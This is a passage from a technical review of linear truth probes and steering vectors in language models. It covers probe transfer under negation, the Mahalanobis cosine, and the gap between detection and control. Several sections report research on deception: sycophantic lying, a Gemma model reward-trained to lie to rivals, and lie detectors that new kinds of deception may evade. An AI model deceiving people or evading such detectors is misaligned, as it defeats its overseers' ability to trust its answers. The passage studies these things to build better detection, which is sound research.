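Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is 3 when the city and country in the statement match and −3 when they don't. Without negation, true statements lie at (1, 3) and false ones at (−1, −3), so the difference of means points along (1, 3). Negated true statements lie at (1, −3), so a probe with weights (1, 3) gives them a score of 1 − 9 = −8, and it gives negated false statements +8. The probe misclassifies every negated statement, although the first coordinate alone would separate true from false in both datasets.

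A failed transfer therefore does not prove that a general direction is absent. Nothing in the probe's training data favoured the first coordinate, because the second separated true from false statements just as well and was larger. Training on both datasets removes the ambiguity. The average true statement is then at (1, 0) and the average false one at (−1, 0), so the difference of means points along the first coordinate only.

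Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that truth occupies two directions in a model's activations, one that reverses under negation and one that does not. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explains. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% and the stable one about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about a third, and by the middle layers the stable direction dominated. An intervention built from an early layer could therefore push negated statements the wrong way, even if its probe looked accurate.

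Whether a probe generalises depends on the model as well as the layer. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the negation test on six topics with eight Llama models. Probes succeeded on none of the topics with Llama 2-7B, four each with Llama 2-13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five with Llama 3.1 70B, and all six with its chat version. Bao and colleagues take this as evidence that only capable models represent truth consistently.

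Their trend is suggestive, but they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar. They also tested each model at only one layer. For Llama 3.1 8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the reversing and stable directions evenly matched, so a probe at a later layer might have done better. Marks and Tegmark's older results don't fit a simple trend with size either. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reports that their difference-of-means probe, trained on ordinary city statements and tested on negated ones, was 75% accurate with Llama 2-13B but 37% accurate with Llama 2-70B.

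Probes fail in a different way on statements that need some computation. In one dataset from Poulis and colleagues, the model has to count to judge statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on two-city lists, which the model can check without really counting, got an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists. The activations therefore contained information about truth that the first probe missed. Five-city statements are also longer, so length may account for part of that probe's drop in performance. For multi-step arithmetic, the activations contained less information about truth, since true and false equations were poorly separated.

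### Evidence for a direction that carries over

Some probes in the same experiments transferred surprisingly well. A probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on factual statements about cities, including negated ones, at layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B. When the prompt asked whether the statement was correct, the average rose to 1.0. Sums and statements about cities have no obvious superficial feature in common.

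Garg tested whether wording could explain Marks and Tegmark's results by training a classifier on the words and letters of each statement, without using a language model. When trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, this classifier got 49%, while the probes on Llama 2-13B and 70B both got 97%. The transfer therefore can't be explained by patterns in the wording that a simple classifier can pick up.

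Bao and colleagues tested a wider range of targets, using probes trained on Llama 3.1 8B with plain statements, both ordinary and negated, from all six topics at once. The probes did better than chance on pairs of statements joined with "and" or "or", on MMLU and TriviaQA questions, on questions about a supplied passage, and on summaries of news articles. They generally did worse on statements joined with "or" than on those joined with "and". Putting wrong answers among the examples in an MMLU prompt made almost no difference, which suggests that the probes classify the last answer, while the earlier text serves as context.

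On MMLU, probes trained on plain statements generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Plain statements may be cleaner training data because they are easy for the model to classify as true or false, while many MMLU questions are too hard for it. If so, a probe trained on the target dataset isn't always the right baseline for judging a transferred one.

Bao and colleagues also checked that the probes were not detecting a truth direction where none existed. When they replaced the trained weights with randomly initialised ones, the AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

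Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each TriviaQA question and kept those that the transferred probe judged true. Accuracy rose from 55.3% across all the answers to 64.1% among the kept answers. From their figures, we can calculate that the filter kept about 93% of the right answers but removed only about 35% of the wrong ones.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tried another remedy, training on many datasets at once. They collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, trained probes on 41, and tested them on the remaining eight, which belonged to three tasks the probes had never seen. Logistic probes reached 69.2% accuracy and difference-of-means probes 70.5%, compared with 64.8% for asking the model whether the answer was right. Accuracy generally rose as they added training tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

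Liu and colleagues saw this as a hopeful sign of a universal truth direction, whereas Azizian and colleagues, who also trained on several tasks and tested on a new one, drew the opposite conclusion. In both experiments, a probe trained on other tasks beat guessing but did worse than a probe trained on the target task, which gives each conclusion some support. For Liu and colleagues' logistic probes, including the target datasets in training raised accuracy from 69% to 79%.

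### Truth as a spectrum

Ying and colleagues propose that general and specific truth directions coexist. Their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis also allows for directions that work in some domains but not others. To test it, they built datasets for five types of truth.

| Type | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
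| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a equals c | If a = b and b = c, then a never equals c |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong |

They added two datasets where lying depends on the situation. For sycophantic lying, they asked Llama 3.3 70B a science question from MMLU, then asked it again after a short biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. They paired each lie with an honest case in which the expert favoured the model's original answer. The model switched only 8.5% of the time.

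In the other dataset, expectation-inverted lying, the model is told to pretend to be a dishonest person and is then given true and false statements. A true statement goes against what the user asked for, so Ying and colleagues count it as the lie.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 in its own domain. Probes trained on one of the five truth types also worked well on the other four. They scored about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, barely better than guessing, and a probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five truth types. But a single probe trained on all the domains together roughly matched the best separate probe for each.

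The expectation-inverted dataset labels true statements as lies, so a probe that tracked factual correctness perfectly would score 0 on it. A low score there isn't a failure to detect truth in the ordinary sense. By the same reasoning, the joint probe must respond to something besides factual correctness, perhaps whether a statement fits what the prompt calls for. That property is broader than truth as Marks and Tegmark define it, and a less obvious target for intervention if the aim is correct answers.

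A shortcut might also explain the strong transfer among the truth types. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the true claims for four of the five types, then altered them to produce the false ones, sometimes by inserting "not". False claims may therefore contain more negations in all four datasets. Ying and colleagues checked the data by hand and used several kinds of alteration, but acknowledge that generated text may still contain such cues.

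They then looked for directions that work in all domains, in some, or in only one. They trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until they had five mutually perpendicular directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical truth to 100% on insider trading examples from an older deception benchmark. Next, they removed further directions that only some domains share and trained a probe on each domain separately. The resulting directions worked well in their own domain but performed close to chance in the others.

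In a separate test, Ying and colleagues erased all the information that a linear probe could use to classify one type of truth, then trained new probes on the other types. These probes still worked on their own type and on some of the others, but failed on the rest. Some directions therefore work for several types of truth but not all. This means an intervention has no single truth direction to target, and the most general direction is not necessarily the best one to steer along. In their steering test, it slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones.

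### What a joint probe can and can't prove

A joint probe can work on every dataset for two different reasons. In the example with negated cities, training on both datasets cancelled the coordinate that reversed and left the one they shared. But suppose a model stored truth about history along one coordinate and truth about arithmetic along another. A history probe with weights (1, 0) and an arithmetic probe with weights (0, 1) would each fail on the other subject. A joint probe with weights (1, 1) could still classify both, because each subject varies only along its own coordinate. With thousands of dimensions, a probe could combine many domains this way.

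Azizian and colleagues found signs of such a patchwork. Their probe trained on all seven tasks was only slightly worse than the separate probes, and it performed about as well as a probe made by adding up their weights. If the separate directions had conflicted, adding them should have reduced performance more.

Testing a probe on a domain absent from its training data is a better way to tell whether it has found a property shared across domains or a patchwork of domain-specific ones, since a patchwork would include nothing specific to the new domain. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on data from every domain in which they report its success, so that success doesn't rule out a patchwork. They warn that new kinds of deception may get past even a broadly trained detector. Defining a domain-general direction by what it can classify is reasonable for building a lie detector, but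 it leaves open whether the model has a single representation of truth.

### Comparing probes by how they score the data

Probes from different domains can transfer well even though their weights often look unrelated. Ying and colleagues attribute this apparent mismatch to ordinary cosine similarity, which treats every dimension of the activation as equally important. In these datasets, activations vary noticeably along fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions in Llama 3.3 70B's residual stream. A probe's weights in the remaining dimensions can take almost any value without affecting how it classifies, but they still count towards the cosine.

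Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by weighting each dimension by how much the test data vary along it:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the test data, true and false together. This quantity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It would be the ordinary cosine if every dimension had the same variance and none were correlated.

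The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. If the test data have a variance of 100 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, with no correlation between them, the top of the formula becomes 100 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 × (−3) = 91. Each square root on the bottom is √(100 + 9) = √109, so the Mahalanobis cosine is 91/109, or about 0.83. The probes give the second coordinate opposite signs, but that coordinate varies so little that they still rank the examples in much the same way.

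The ordinary and negated city statements in the earlier example also gave these directions. For those negated statements, the formula gives −1, which matches the complete reversal. The ordinary cosine is −0.8 in both cases, so it cannot be used to distinguish them.

Across pairs of datasets, a linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was close to zero for most pairs, even though some of them transferred almost perfectly, such as definitional to empirical truth with an AUROC of 0.99. This weakens the geometric part of Azizian and colleagues' argument, which relied on ordinary cosines that explained only 35% of the variation in their own transfer results. It doesn't affect the transfer failures, which they measured directly.

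A follow-up paper by three researchers, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, extended the result to two smaller models, several layers and 24 datasets, some of which had nothing to do with truth. They report an R² above 0.93 throughout, while the ordinary cosine fell as low as 0.06. They also proved why the relationship is nearly a straight line. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false examples, divided by the spread of scores within each class. If there are equally many true and false examples and the scores follow bell curves, then

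AUROC = Φ(s/√2), and cos_Σ ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the approximation holds when the reference probe separates the test data very well. Both quantities rise with s and then level off, so the bends in the two curves mostly cancel. At s = 1 the AUROC is 0.76 and the cosine 0.45. At s = 2 they are 0.92 and 0.71.

The proof also helps explain the 98%. The expression s/√(4 + s²) is the correlation between a probe's scores and the true labels. When the reference probe is nearly perfect, its scores nearly match the labels, so comparing another probe with it is close to measuring that probe's accuracy. The Mahalanobis cosine is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it, because computing it requires labelled data from the new domain, which could be used to test the probe directly.

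There are two more reasons for caution about interventions. The relationship is weaker for the difference of means (R² = 0.79), the direction many interventions use. Directions with similar scores can also have different effects when added to an activation. For example, adding (1, 3) raises the second coordinate, while adding (1, −3) lowers it. Later layers may respond strongly to that coordinate even if its variance in the data is small.

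### When the labels give the answer away

Some failures to transfer come from the training data and are weak evidence about the model. In Marks and Tegmark's dataset of statements that one number is larger than another, Garg's text classifier predicted the labels with 99% accuracy without any information about what the numbers meant, because a statement that starts with a big number is usually true. When the statements are that one number is smaller than another, those starting with a big number are usually false, and the same classifier's accuracy was 0%. A difference-of-means probe got 7% on this transfer on Llama 2-13B, close to the text classifier's result, and 55% on Llama 2-70B.

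Surface cues also affect probes trained on a model's own answers, since wrong answers may differ from right ones in length or style. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove these cues by changing what the probe predicts. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was the right verdict. If a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney, "False" is labelled 1 and "True" is labelled 0. If it answers Canberra, the labels are reversed. With equal numbers of all four combinations of right or wrong answer and "True" or "False", neither the answer's length nor the added word predicts the label by itself.

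One study trained small neural networks as probes on TriviaQA, using three chat models with two to three billion parameters, and compared them with networks trained in the usual way to label answers right or wrong. It then tested both, without retraining, on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, and PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things.

| Model | Probe labels | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
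|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Balanced verdicts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Right or wrong | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Balanced verdicts | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Right or wrong | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Balanced verdicts | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Right or wrong | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The balanced probes had the higher AUROC in five of the six transfers, but on Gemma and Llama they scored lower on TriviaQA itself. This is what one would expect if probes trained on the usual labels learn shortcuts that work only on that dataset. However, the balanced probes also read the activation at the added word, while the usual ones read it at the end of the answer. Bhandari and colleagues point out that they would need to train both at the same token to isolate the effect of the labels.

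They also warn that a neural network can combine cues that balancing has made useless individually. If right answers tend to be short, the network could learn that "True" is usually the correct verdict after a short answer, which would bring back the old shortcut. The better transfer suggests that the probes rely less on shortcuts, but it doesn't show that they have stopped using them.

Probes that are neural networks with several layers are of limited use for steering, because they don't supply a single direction to add to the activations. Linear probes do, but they usually performed worse. On Gemma, the difference-of-means probe trained on TriviaQA verdicts was no better than guessing on PopQA. On Qwen, it was the best probe on PopQA, with an AUROC of 0.67, even though it had done poorly on TriviaQA. Accuracy on the training dataset would therefore have been a bad guide to which direction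 to use.

The signal that transfers may span more than one dimension, whereas a standard steering vector shifts activations along only one. When Bhandari and colleagues compressed Gemma's activations to their 16 main dimensions, the neural network probes kept about three quarters of their above-chance performance on TriviaQA and HaluEval but fell to chance on PopQA. The probes needed about 256 dimensions to keep their PopQA performance intact.

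## Whether a direction that detects truth also changes what the model says

A probe can generalise perfectly to new data even if intervening along its direction doesn't change the model's output. This can happen because activations contain a lot of information that later layers may not use, including traces of the prompt that earlier layers passed along unchanged.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes between weakly decodable, strongly decodable and steerable properties. A property is weakly decodable if a linear probe can read it from data similar to the probe's training data. It is strongly decodable if the same probe still works after researchers alter the inputs in a way that changes the property, as adding "not" changes the truth of a statement. It is steerable if the model uses the signal the probe reads to make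 decisions. Even strong decodability does not establish this, so researchers have to change the signal and see whether the output changes.

### Flipping a judgment with a direction from other data

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark tested whether truth directions from one dataset change a model's verdicts on another. They took directions from statements about cities or the sizes of numbers and applied them to statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Each prompt gave LLaMA 2 two translations with their correct labels ("TRUE" or "FALSE"), then a third translation followed by "This statement is:". The researchers shifted the residual stream along the direction at the end of the third translation, where swapping activations had earlier changed the verdict. They set the size of the shift using only the data that produced the directions, so this was a frozen transfer test.

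For each group of statements they recorded D, the average probability of "TRUE" minus the average probability of "FALSE". The effect of making false statements look true is

(D₋* − D₋) / (D₊ − D₋)

where D₊ and D₋ are the values for true and false statements without intervention, and D₋* is the value for false statements after the shift. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels real true ones. Suppose D is 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the shift raises the latter to 0.3. The effect is then 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. With these starting values, any effect below 0.5 would leave the average false statement leaning towards "FALSE". The formula for making true statements look false is the mirror image.

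| Training data | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Probe weights | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | Probe weights | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
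| "Larger than" | Probe weights | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Probe weights | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Probe weights | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

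Counting changes from false to true and from true to false together, the difference of means worked best in seven of the eight combinations of truth dataset and model, all except the plain city statements on the 70B model. Li and colleagues found the same ordering on TruthfulQA. Probes from all the methods classified the translations with very similar accuracy, but on the 13B model the difference of means from city statements was about six times as effective as the probe weights at making false statements look true.

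Probes that detected truth more accurately sometimes had less effect on the model's output. Training on "smaller than" statements as well as "larger than" ones made the probes more accurate on the translations, but on the 13B model it cut the effect of the difference-of-means direction from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and don't explain it.

The last two rows cast doubt on the idea that these directions work because they represent truth. Their directions come from text that states no facts and ends in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. Probes trained on this text detect truth poorly, and on some datasets they do worse than guessing. But its difference-of-means direction made the model treat false translations as true about as well as some of the truth directions did. One possible reason is that true translations are also more probable text.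 Across these statements, truth has a correlation of 0.95 with the log probability that LLaMA 2 70B assigns.

Truth and plausibility have a correlation of −0.89 in negated translations, so testing on those would separate the two. If a direction made false negated statements look true to the model, plausibility alone could not explain the effect. The reported effects all come from translations without negation, so they show that a direction from one subject can change the model's verdicts on another, but not that it does so by acting on truth.

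### General and specific directions on factual questions

If general and specific truth directions coexist, as the spectrum hypothesis holds, a model might use only some of them. Ying and colleagues tested this by steering with both kinds, which they had separated by repeatedly removing a probe's direction and training a new probe on what remained. To remove a direction v, scaled to length one, they replace every activation h with

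h − (h·v)v

The new activations have no component along v, so the next probe must find a different direction. After the general directions are removed, a probe trained on a single domain finds one specific to that domain.

Suppose activations have three coordinates. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones on any subject. The second follows the same rule for history statements but is 0 for arithmetic, and the third follows it for arithmetic but is 0 for history. With equal numbers of history and arithmetic statements, the difference of means points along (2, 1, 1). Projecting out this direction moves true history statements from (1, 1, 0) to (0, ½, −½) and true arithmetic statements from (1, 0, 1) to (0, −½, ½), with the false ones at the opposite points. The two subjects now cancel, so the difference of means over both is zero. But a difference-of-means probe fitted to history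 alone points along (0, 1, −1), which classifies every history statement correctly and every arithmetic statement wrongly.

The example also shows that the method doesn't fully separate the general direction from the specific ones. The direction it labels "general" is mostly the first coordinate, but it includes some of each specific coordinate.

For the steering test, Ying and colleagues extracted 14 specific directions and one general direction from Llama 3.1 8B, using their own data and several older sets. They tested these on SimpleQA Verified, which they had not used to find the directions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, taken from another question, so that a person's name competed with another person's name. Their measure was the change in

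log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

which is the logarithm of the odds between the two. At layer 15 they added each direction, multiplied by −2, to a constant that the layer adds at every token. (The minus sign is presumably there because their probes give lies the higher score.)

The specific directions raised the log-odds by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered them by 0.07. These changes are very small. If only two answers are possible and the odds start at 2:1 in favour of the correct one, its probability is 66.7%. Adding 0.05 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^0.05, or about 1.05, which raises the probability to 67.8%. Subtracting 0.07 multiplies the odds by about 0.93, which lowers it to 65.1%.

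The effects were largest, at about +0.10 and −0.11, on the tenth of questions where the model most strongly favoured the correct answer. If the odds of the correct answer were 100:1, these shifts would move its probability from 99.0% to 99.1% or 98.9%. The interventions had almost no effect on roughly the lowest tenth, where the model preferred the wrong answer. Ying and colleagues therefore describe them as changing confidence rather than reliably flipping answers.

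The specific directions probably would not help the model write more correct answers. They mainly lowered the probability of the wrong answer and barely changed that of the correct one. Since the wrong answer belonged to a different question, the model was probably unlikely to give it anyway. The general direction raised the probability of both answers, but raised that of the wrong one more. It might even have scored higher than the specific directions on a test that measured only the probability of writing the correct answer.

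The comparison between general and specific steering also uses only one general direction. The specific direction for sycophancy did more harm than the general one, so the general direction's effect of −0.07 lies within the range of the specific directions' effects. Ying and colleagues don't report results for random directions in this test, so it's hard to know whether steering by the same amount in an arbitrary direction would have had as large an effect.

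### Why the general direction might fail

Ying and colleagues suggest two reasons for the general direction's negative effect. One is that it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, while SimpleQA tests only facts. The harm done by the sycophancy direction supports this first explanation. The other is superposition, meaning that the general direction may be a sum of specific directions. A probe could find this sum, but only the specific directions would influence the model's output.

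Superposition alone does not easily explain a negative effect. The effects of small shifts along different directions roughly add up, so a shift along a sum of helpful directions should also help. The benefit could be small if much of the shift goes into components that don't affect the model's output, but the shift can only do harm if at least one component is harmful. Sycophancy is the obvious candidate, so the two explanations conflict less than they first appear to. The components cannot be the 14 specific directions in the test, because projecting out the general directions makes the specific ones perpendicular to them.

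If refitting the general direction without any sycophancy data made its effect as positive as that of the specific directions, the mixture was the problem. If the effect instead fell to about zero, that would favour the view that the model doesn't use the direction. Another test would be to steer the model on questions where an expert in the prompt backs a wrong answer. A direction that mixes facts with sycophancy might do harm on trivia but should make the model agree with the expert less often, whereas a direction that the model ignores should have little effect on either.

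A general direction can steer better than a specific one. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) concerns a model's decision to call an external tool, such as a search engine. A direction from a set-up with three tools also worked on six other tools. With both vectors at the same length, it had more effect than the tool's own direction for five of the six, and came within 12% for the sixth. The decision to call a tool may be much the same for every tool, but it's less clear that getting a capital city right and resisting an expert's opinion have a step in common.

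### Perfect detection with weak control

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a gap between detection and control. Gemma 2 2B, a small chat model from Google, invented an answer to about 70% of questions about made-up names, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe distinguished made-up names from real ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of name also separated them perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

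The researchers built a steering direction from the model's output weights, which hold one vector for each token. They averaged the vectors for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "The". Steering with this direction reduced how often the model made things up from about 70% to 40%, without causing refusals on 50 real questions. But when they removed the activation's component along the direction, the model's next-token prediction for Norlandia hardly changed. A much larger part of the activation promoted repeating the name.

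The positive case was a formatting choice, whether the model wraps its output in the marks that set off code. A single direction from the output weights both detected these marks and removed them from every answer, which none of 100 random directions of the same length did. The method can therefore produce strong control in this model, so the weak results on invented names are harder to blame on it.

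Galeone and colleagues put more weight on geometry. The cautious direction and a similar one for refusals had a cosine of 0.12 in one model and between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models. They took this stability as a signature of the gap, though they found that the cosine does not predict whether steering works. The word lists may account for much of this similarity. "I" counts positively in both directions, "The" negatively in both, and "It" positively in one and negatively in the other. That overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11 if all the token vectors were equally long and perpendicular to one another.

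They also tried rotating the cautious direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% on obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% on plausible ones, and the model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. But this test compared the rotated direction only with no intervention. In a trial on 20 invented names, the rotated direction produced 18 refusals and the unrotated one 17, so the rotation may have added little.

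*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison of directions. In the study, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a heading, such as "Reasoning" or "Code", before each step. A linear probe separated the two headings almost perfectly, with an AUROC that rounded to 1.000. Steering along the probe's weights left 1.235 tool calls per maths question, compared with 0.235 for steering along a difference of means. Random directions and directions from shuffled labels had substantially weaker effects than the probe's direction, so the probe's direction had some influence, but much less than its accuracy would suggest. The researchers had chosen the layer by how well the difference of means worked there, which may have favoured that method.

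### A better truth probe that is a weaker lever

Some of the gap arises because the labels don't determine what a probe learns. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and then either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell the ally the truth and the rival the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those could be tracking either. Adding conversations with rivals to the training data forces the probe to track the true value.

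The difference was extreme in a version of Gemma 2 9B trained with rewards to deceive rivals. In conversations with rivals, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 at the last layer, and the mixed probe had 1.000. Someone relying on the ally-trained probe might conclude that the model no longer represented the truth, even though the mixed probe could still detect it perfectly.

The ranking reversed for steering. Jayabahu steered a Gemma model that had been instructed to deceive rivals, using each direction at layer 32, and counted truthful answers to rivals when the secret value was 1. Without steering, 42% were truthful. Steering along the mixed direction gave rates from 37% to 52%, while the ally-trained direction gave rates from 16% to 93%. At layers 8 and 16, where the two directions nearly coincide, neither had an advantage. A plausible explanation is that by the later layers the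 ally-trained direction mostly tracks the answer the model is about to give, and that steering this has more effect than steering the representation of the fact behind it, but the experiments don't establish this.

However, neither direction made the model honest. At layer 24, a strong positive push along either one made the model answer 1 every time, so all its answers were truthful when the secret value was 1 and false when it was 0. In an evaluation that used only secrets with the value 1, the push would have appeared to eliminate deception. The same problem can affect any truthfulness benchmark where the correct answers share a feature, such as starting with "No", because a constant push can raise the score by making that feature more likely.

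### What random directions rule out

Adding a random direction of the same length measures how much an arbitrary change of that size affects the output. If the chosen direction has a clearly larger effect, general disruption cannot explain the result, but the direction may still not represent the property it is named after. In Marks and Tegmark's experiment, a direction derived from likely and unlikely text had a large effect on the model's verdicts of truth. A direction for something merely correlated with truth can therefore be a much stricter control than a random one.

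The comparison with random directions also has to use pushes of equal size. *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) studied directions for empathy in chat models and scaled each one by how much activations vary along it. Activations vary little along a typical random direction, so the random pushes were shorter and barely changed the text. In a separate comparison with 12 random directions of equal length, a direction for emotional warmth raised a classifier's score in Qwen 2.5 7B by 0.29, while the random ones raised it by 0.016 on average.

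That gain was about a quarter of the natural gap between the model's responses to emotional and neutral prompts, so steering had a real but partial effect. The gain was larger than for any of the 12 random directions, but the lowest p-value possible with 12 controls is 1/13, or about 0.08. A test that relies on random directions alone needs many more of them, like the 100 in the formatting experiment.

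Steering near the last layer may also beat random directions simply by raising the score of the word the researcher hopes to see. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) checks for this in experiments that switch a model from one tool to another. The steering direction still worked at middle layers without the part that lines up with the tool names' output vectors, so there it was influencing the choice of tool before the model wrote the name. The same check would be useful for truth directions, especially in tests that ask for the word "TRUE".

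### When a null result only means a weak push

Random directions can also make a failure look more conclusive than it is. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted errors into Gemma 2 9B's written reasoning and sorted the results by whether the model ignored the error, corrected it or followed it to a wrong answer. Probes predicted the outcome from the activations fairly well. The best linear probe for predicting whether the model would follow the error had an AUROC of 0.78, and a small neural network was 86% accurate.

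Jia and Mu then steered with the weights of a linear probe from layer 21 and generated 11,556 continuations, varying the strength, the layer and the dataset. In 726 attempts, steering never made the model follow an error it had ignored. Where the model had followed the error, it still gave a wrong answer 88% to 97% of the time at every strength. Steering with four random directions also had no effect. The apparent rise in the error rate from 5% to 30% in an early summary came from pooling cases that always failed with cases that never did.

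If neither the chosen direction nor the random ones have an effect, either the model doesn't use the direction or the push was too small to matter. The largest push in Jia and Mu's experiments had a length of 10. Jayabahu, who also used Gemma 2 9B, found that the median length of an activation grew from 83 at layer 8 to 860 at layer 40. If activations had similar lengths in Jia and Mu's runs, the largest push at layer 21 was between 1% and 12% of the activation's length.

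Pushes of that size had no clear effect in Jayabahu's experiments either. Pushes along the mixed direction of up to 8.6% of the activation's length left the rate of truthful answers to rivals at 21% to 23% across both secret values. The changes described above appeared only with larger pushes. On a deceptive version of Qwen 2.5 14B, pushing along the mixed direction had no effect at 1.09 times the activation's length, but at 2.18 times it made 57% of answers truthful when the secret value was 1.

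Jia and Mu's own follow-up found something similar. When they steered with eight directions together, 14 of 57 cases (25%) changed from following the error to another outcome, compared with at most 5% for any single direction. A different set of eight, made up of one difference of means and the seven main axes along which the error-following cases varied, had a smaller effect, so the effect did not depend only on the number of directions. The original null result therefore applies to single directions at modest strengths, and leaves open whether the model uses the signal that the probes detect.

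Pushing an activation by more than its own length takes the model far from any state that ordinary text produces, so a response to such a push is poor evidence that the model normally uses the direction. When a direction fails, a positive control at the same layer and strength is more useful than ever stronger pushes. In the Qwen experiment, the ally-trained direction made all the answers truthful at 1.09 times the activation's length when the value was 1. The mixed direction's failure at that strength therefore cannot be explained by the choice of layer or by every push of that size being too weak.

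The measuring instrument also needs a positive control. Jisun found that a direction for understanding another person's feelings changed the wording of replies considerably but left the classifier's score for understanding flat. But the classifier also couldn't reliably distinguish between the replies in 16 pairs that differed in how much understanding they expressed, so Jisun calls the effect unmeasurable rather than absent. The emotional warmth result in Gemma is more convincing evidence of a failure, because the instruments could measure warmth, and steering more strongly changed the text substantially without a lasting rise in the score.

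A model's starting rate of honesty can also hide the effect of steering. The reward-trained Gemma model told rivals the truth 0% of the time before steering, so the experiment could detect an increase in honesty but not a decrease.

An experiment that removes a direction, instead of adding it, also needs to check whether the information can still be read from the remaining activations. Jayabahu projected the mixed direction out of Gemma's activations and found that the model behaved as before, but a new probe could still read the secret value perfectly. Removing up to eight directions made the value harder to read at one layer, but probes still did better than chance. Because the information was still available to the model, its unchanged behaviour could not show whether it used that information.

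## How steering vectors fare when the prompt or the dataset changes

Some tests of steering on behaviours other than truthfulness are larger and more systematic. They cover dozens of datasets, measure the effect on each input as well as the average effect, and compare a transferred vector with one built for the target. Many use contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2023.

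### Contrastive activation addition

CAA starts from multiple-choice questions where one answer shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example for short-sightedness, in which the model chooses between (A) 100 dollars after a week and (B) 10 dollars right now. The researcher runs the model on each question twice, once with "B" already filled in as the answer and once with "A", and records the residual stream at that letter in a middle layer. The steering vector is the average difference:

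v = mean of [a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋)]

Here x is the question, y₊ is the answer that shows the behaviour, y₋ is the other answer, and a is the activation. The vector v is again a difference of means, but the two activations in each pair share a question, so most of the topic-specific content cancels. Researchers also shuffle the options so that y₊ is "A" about half the time, because otherwise v would partly encode the difference between the option letters. To steer, they add λv to the residual stream, where λ is the strength.

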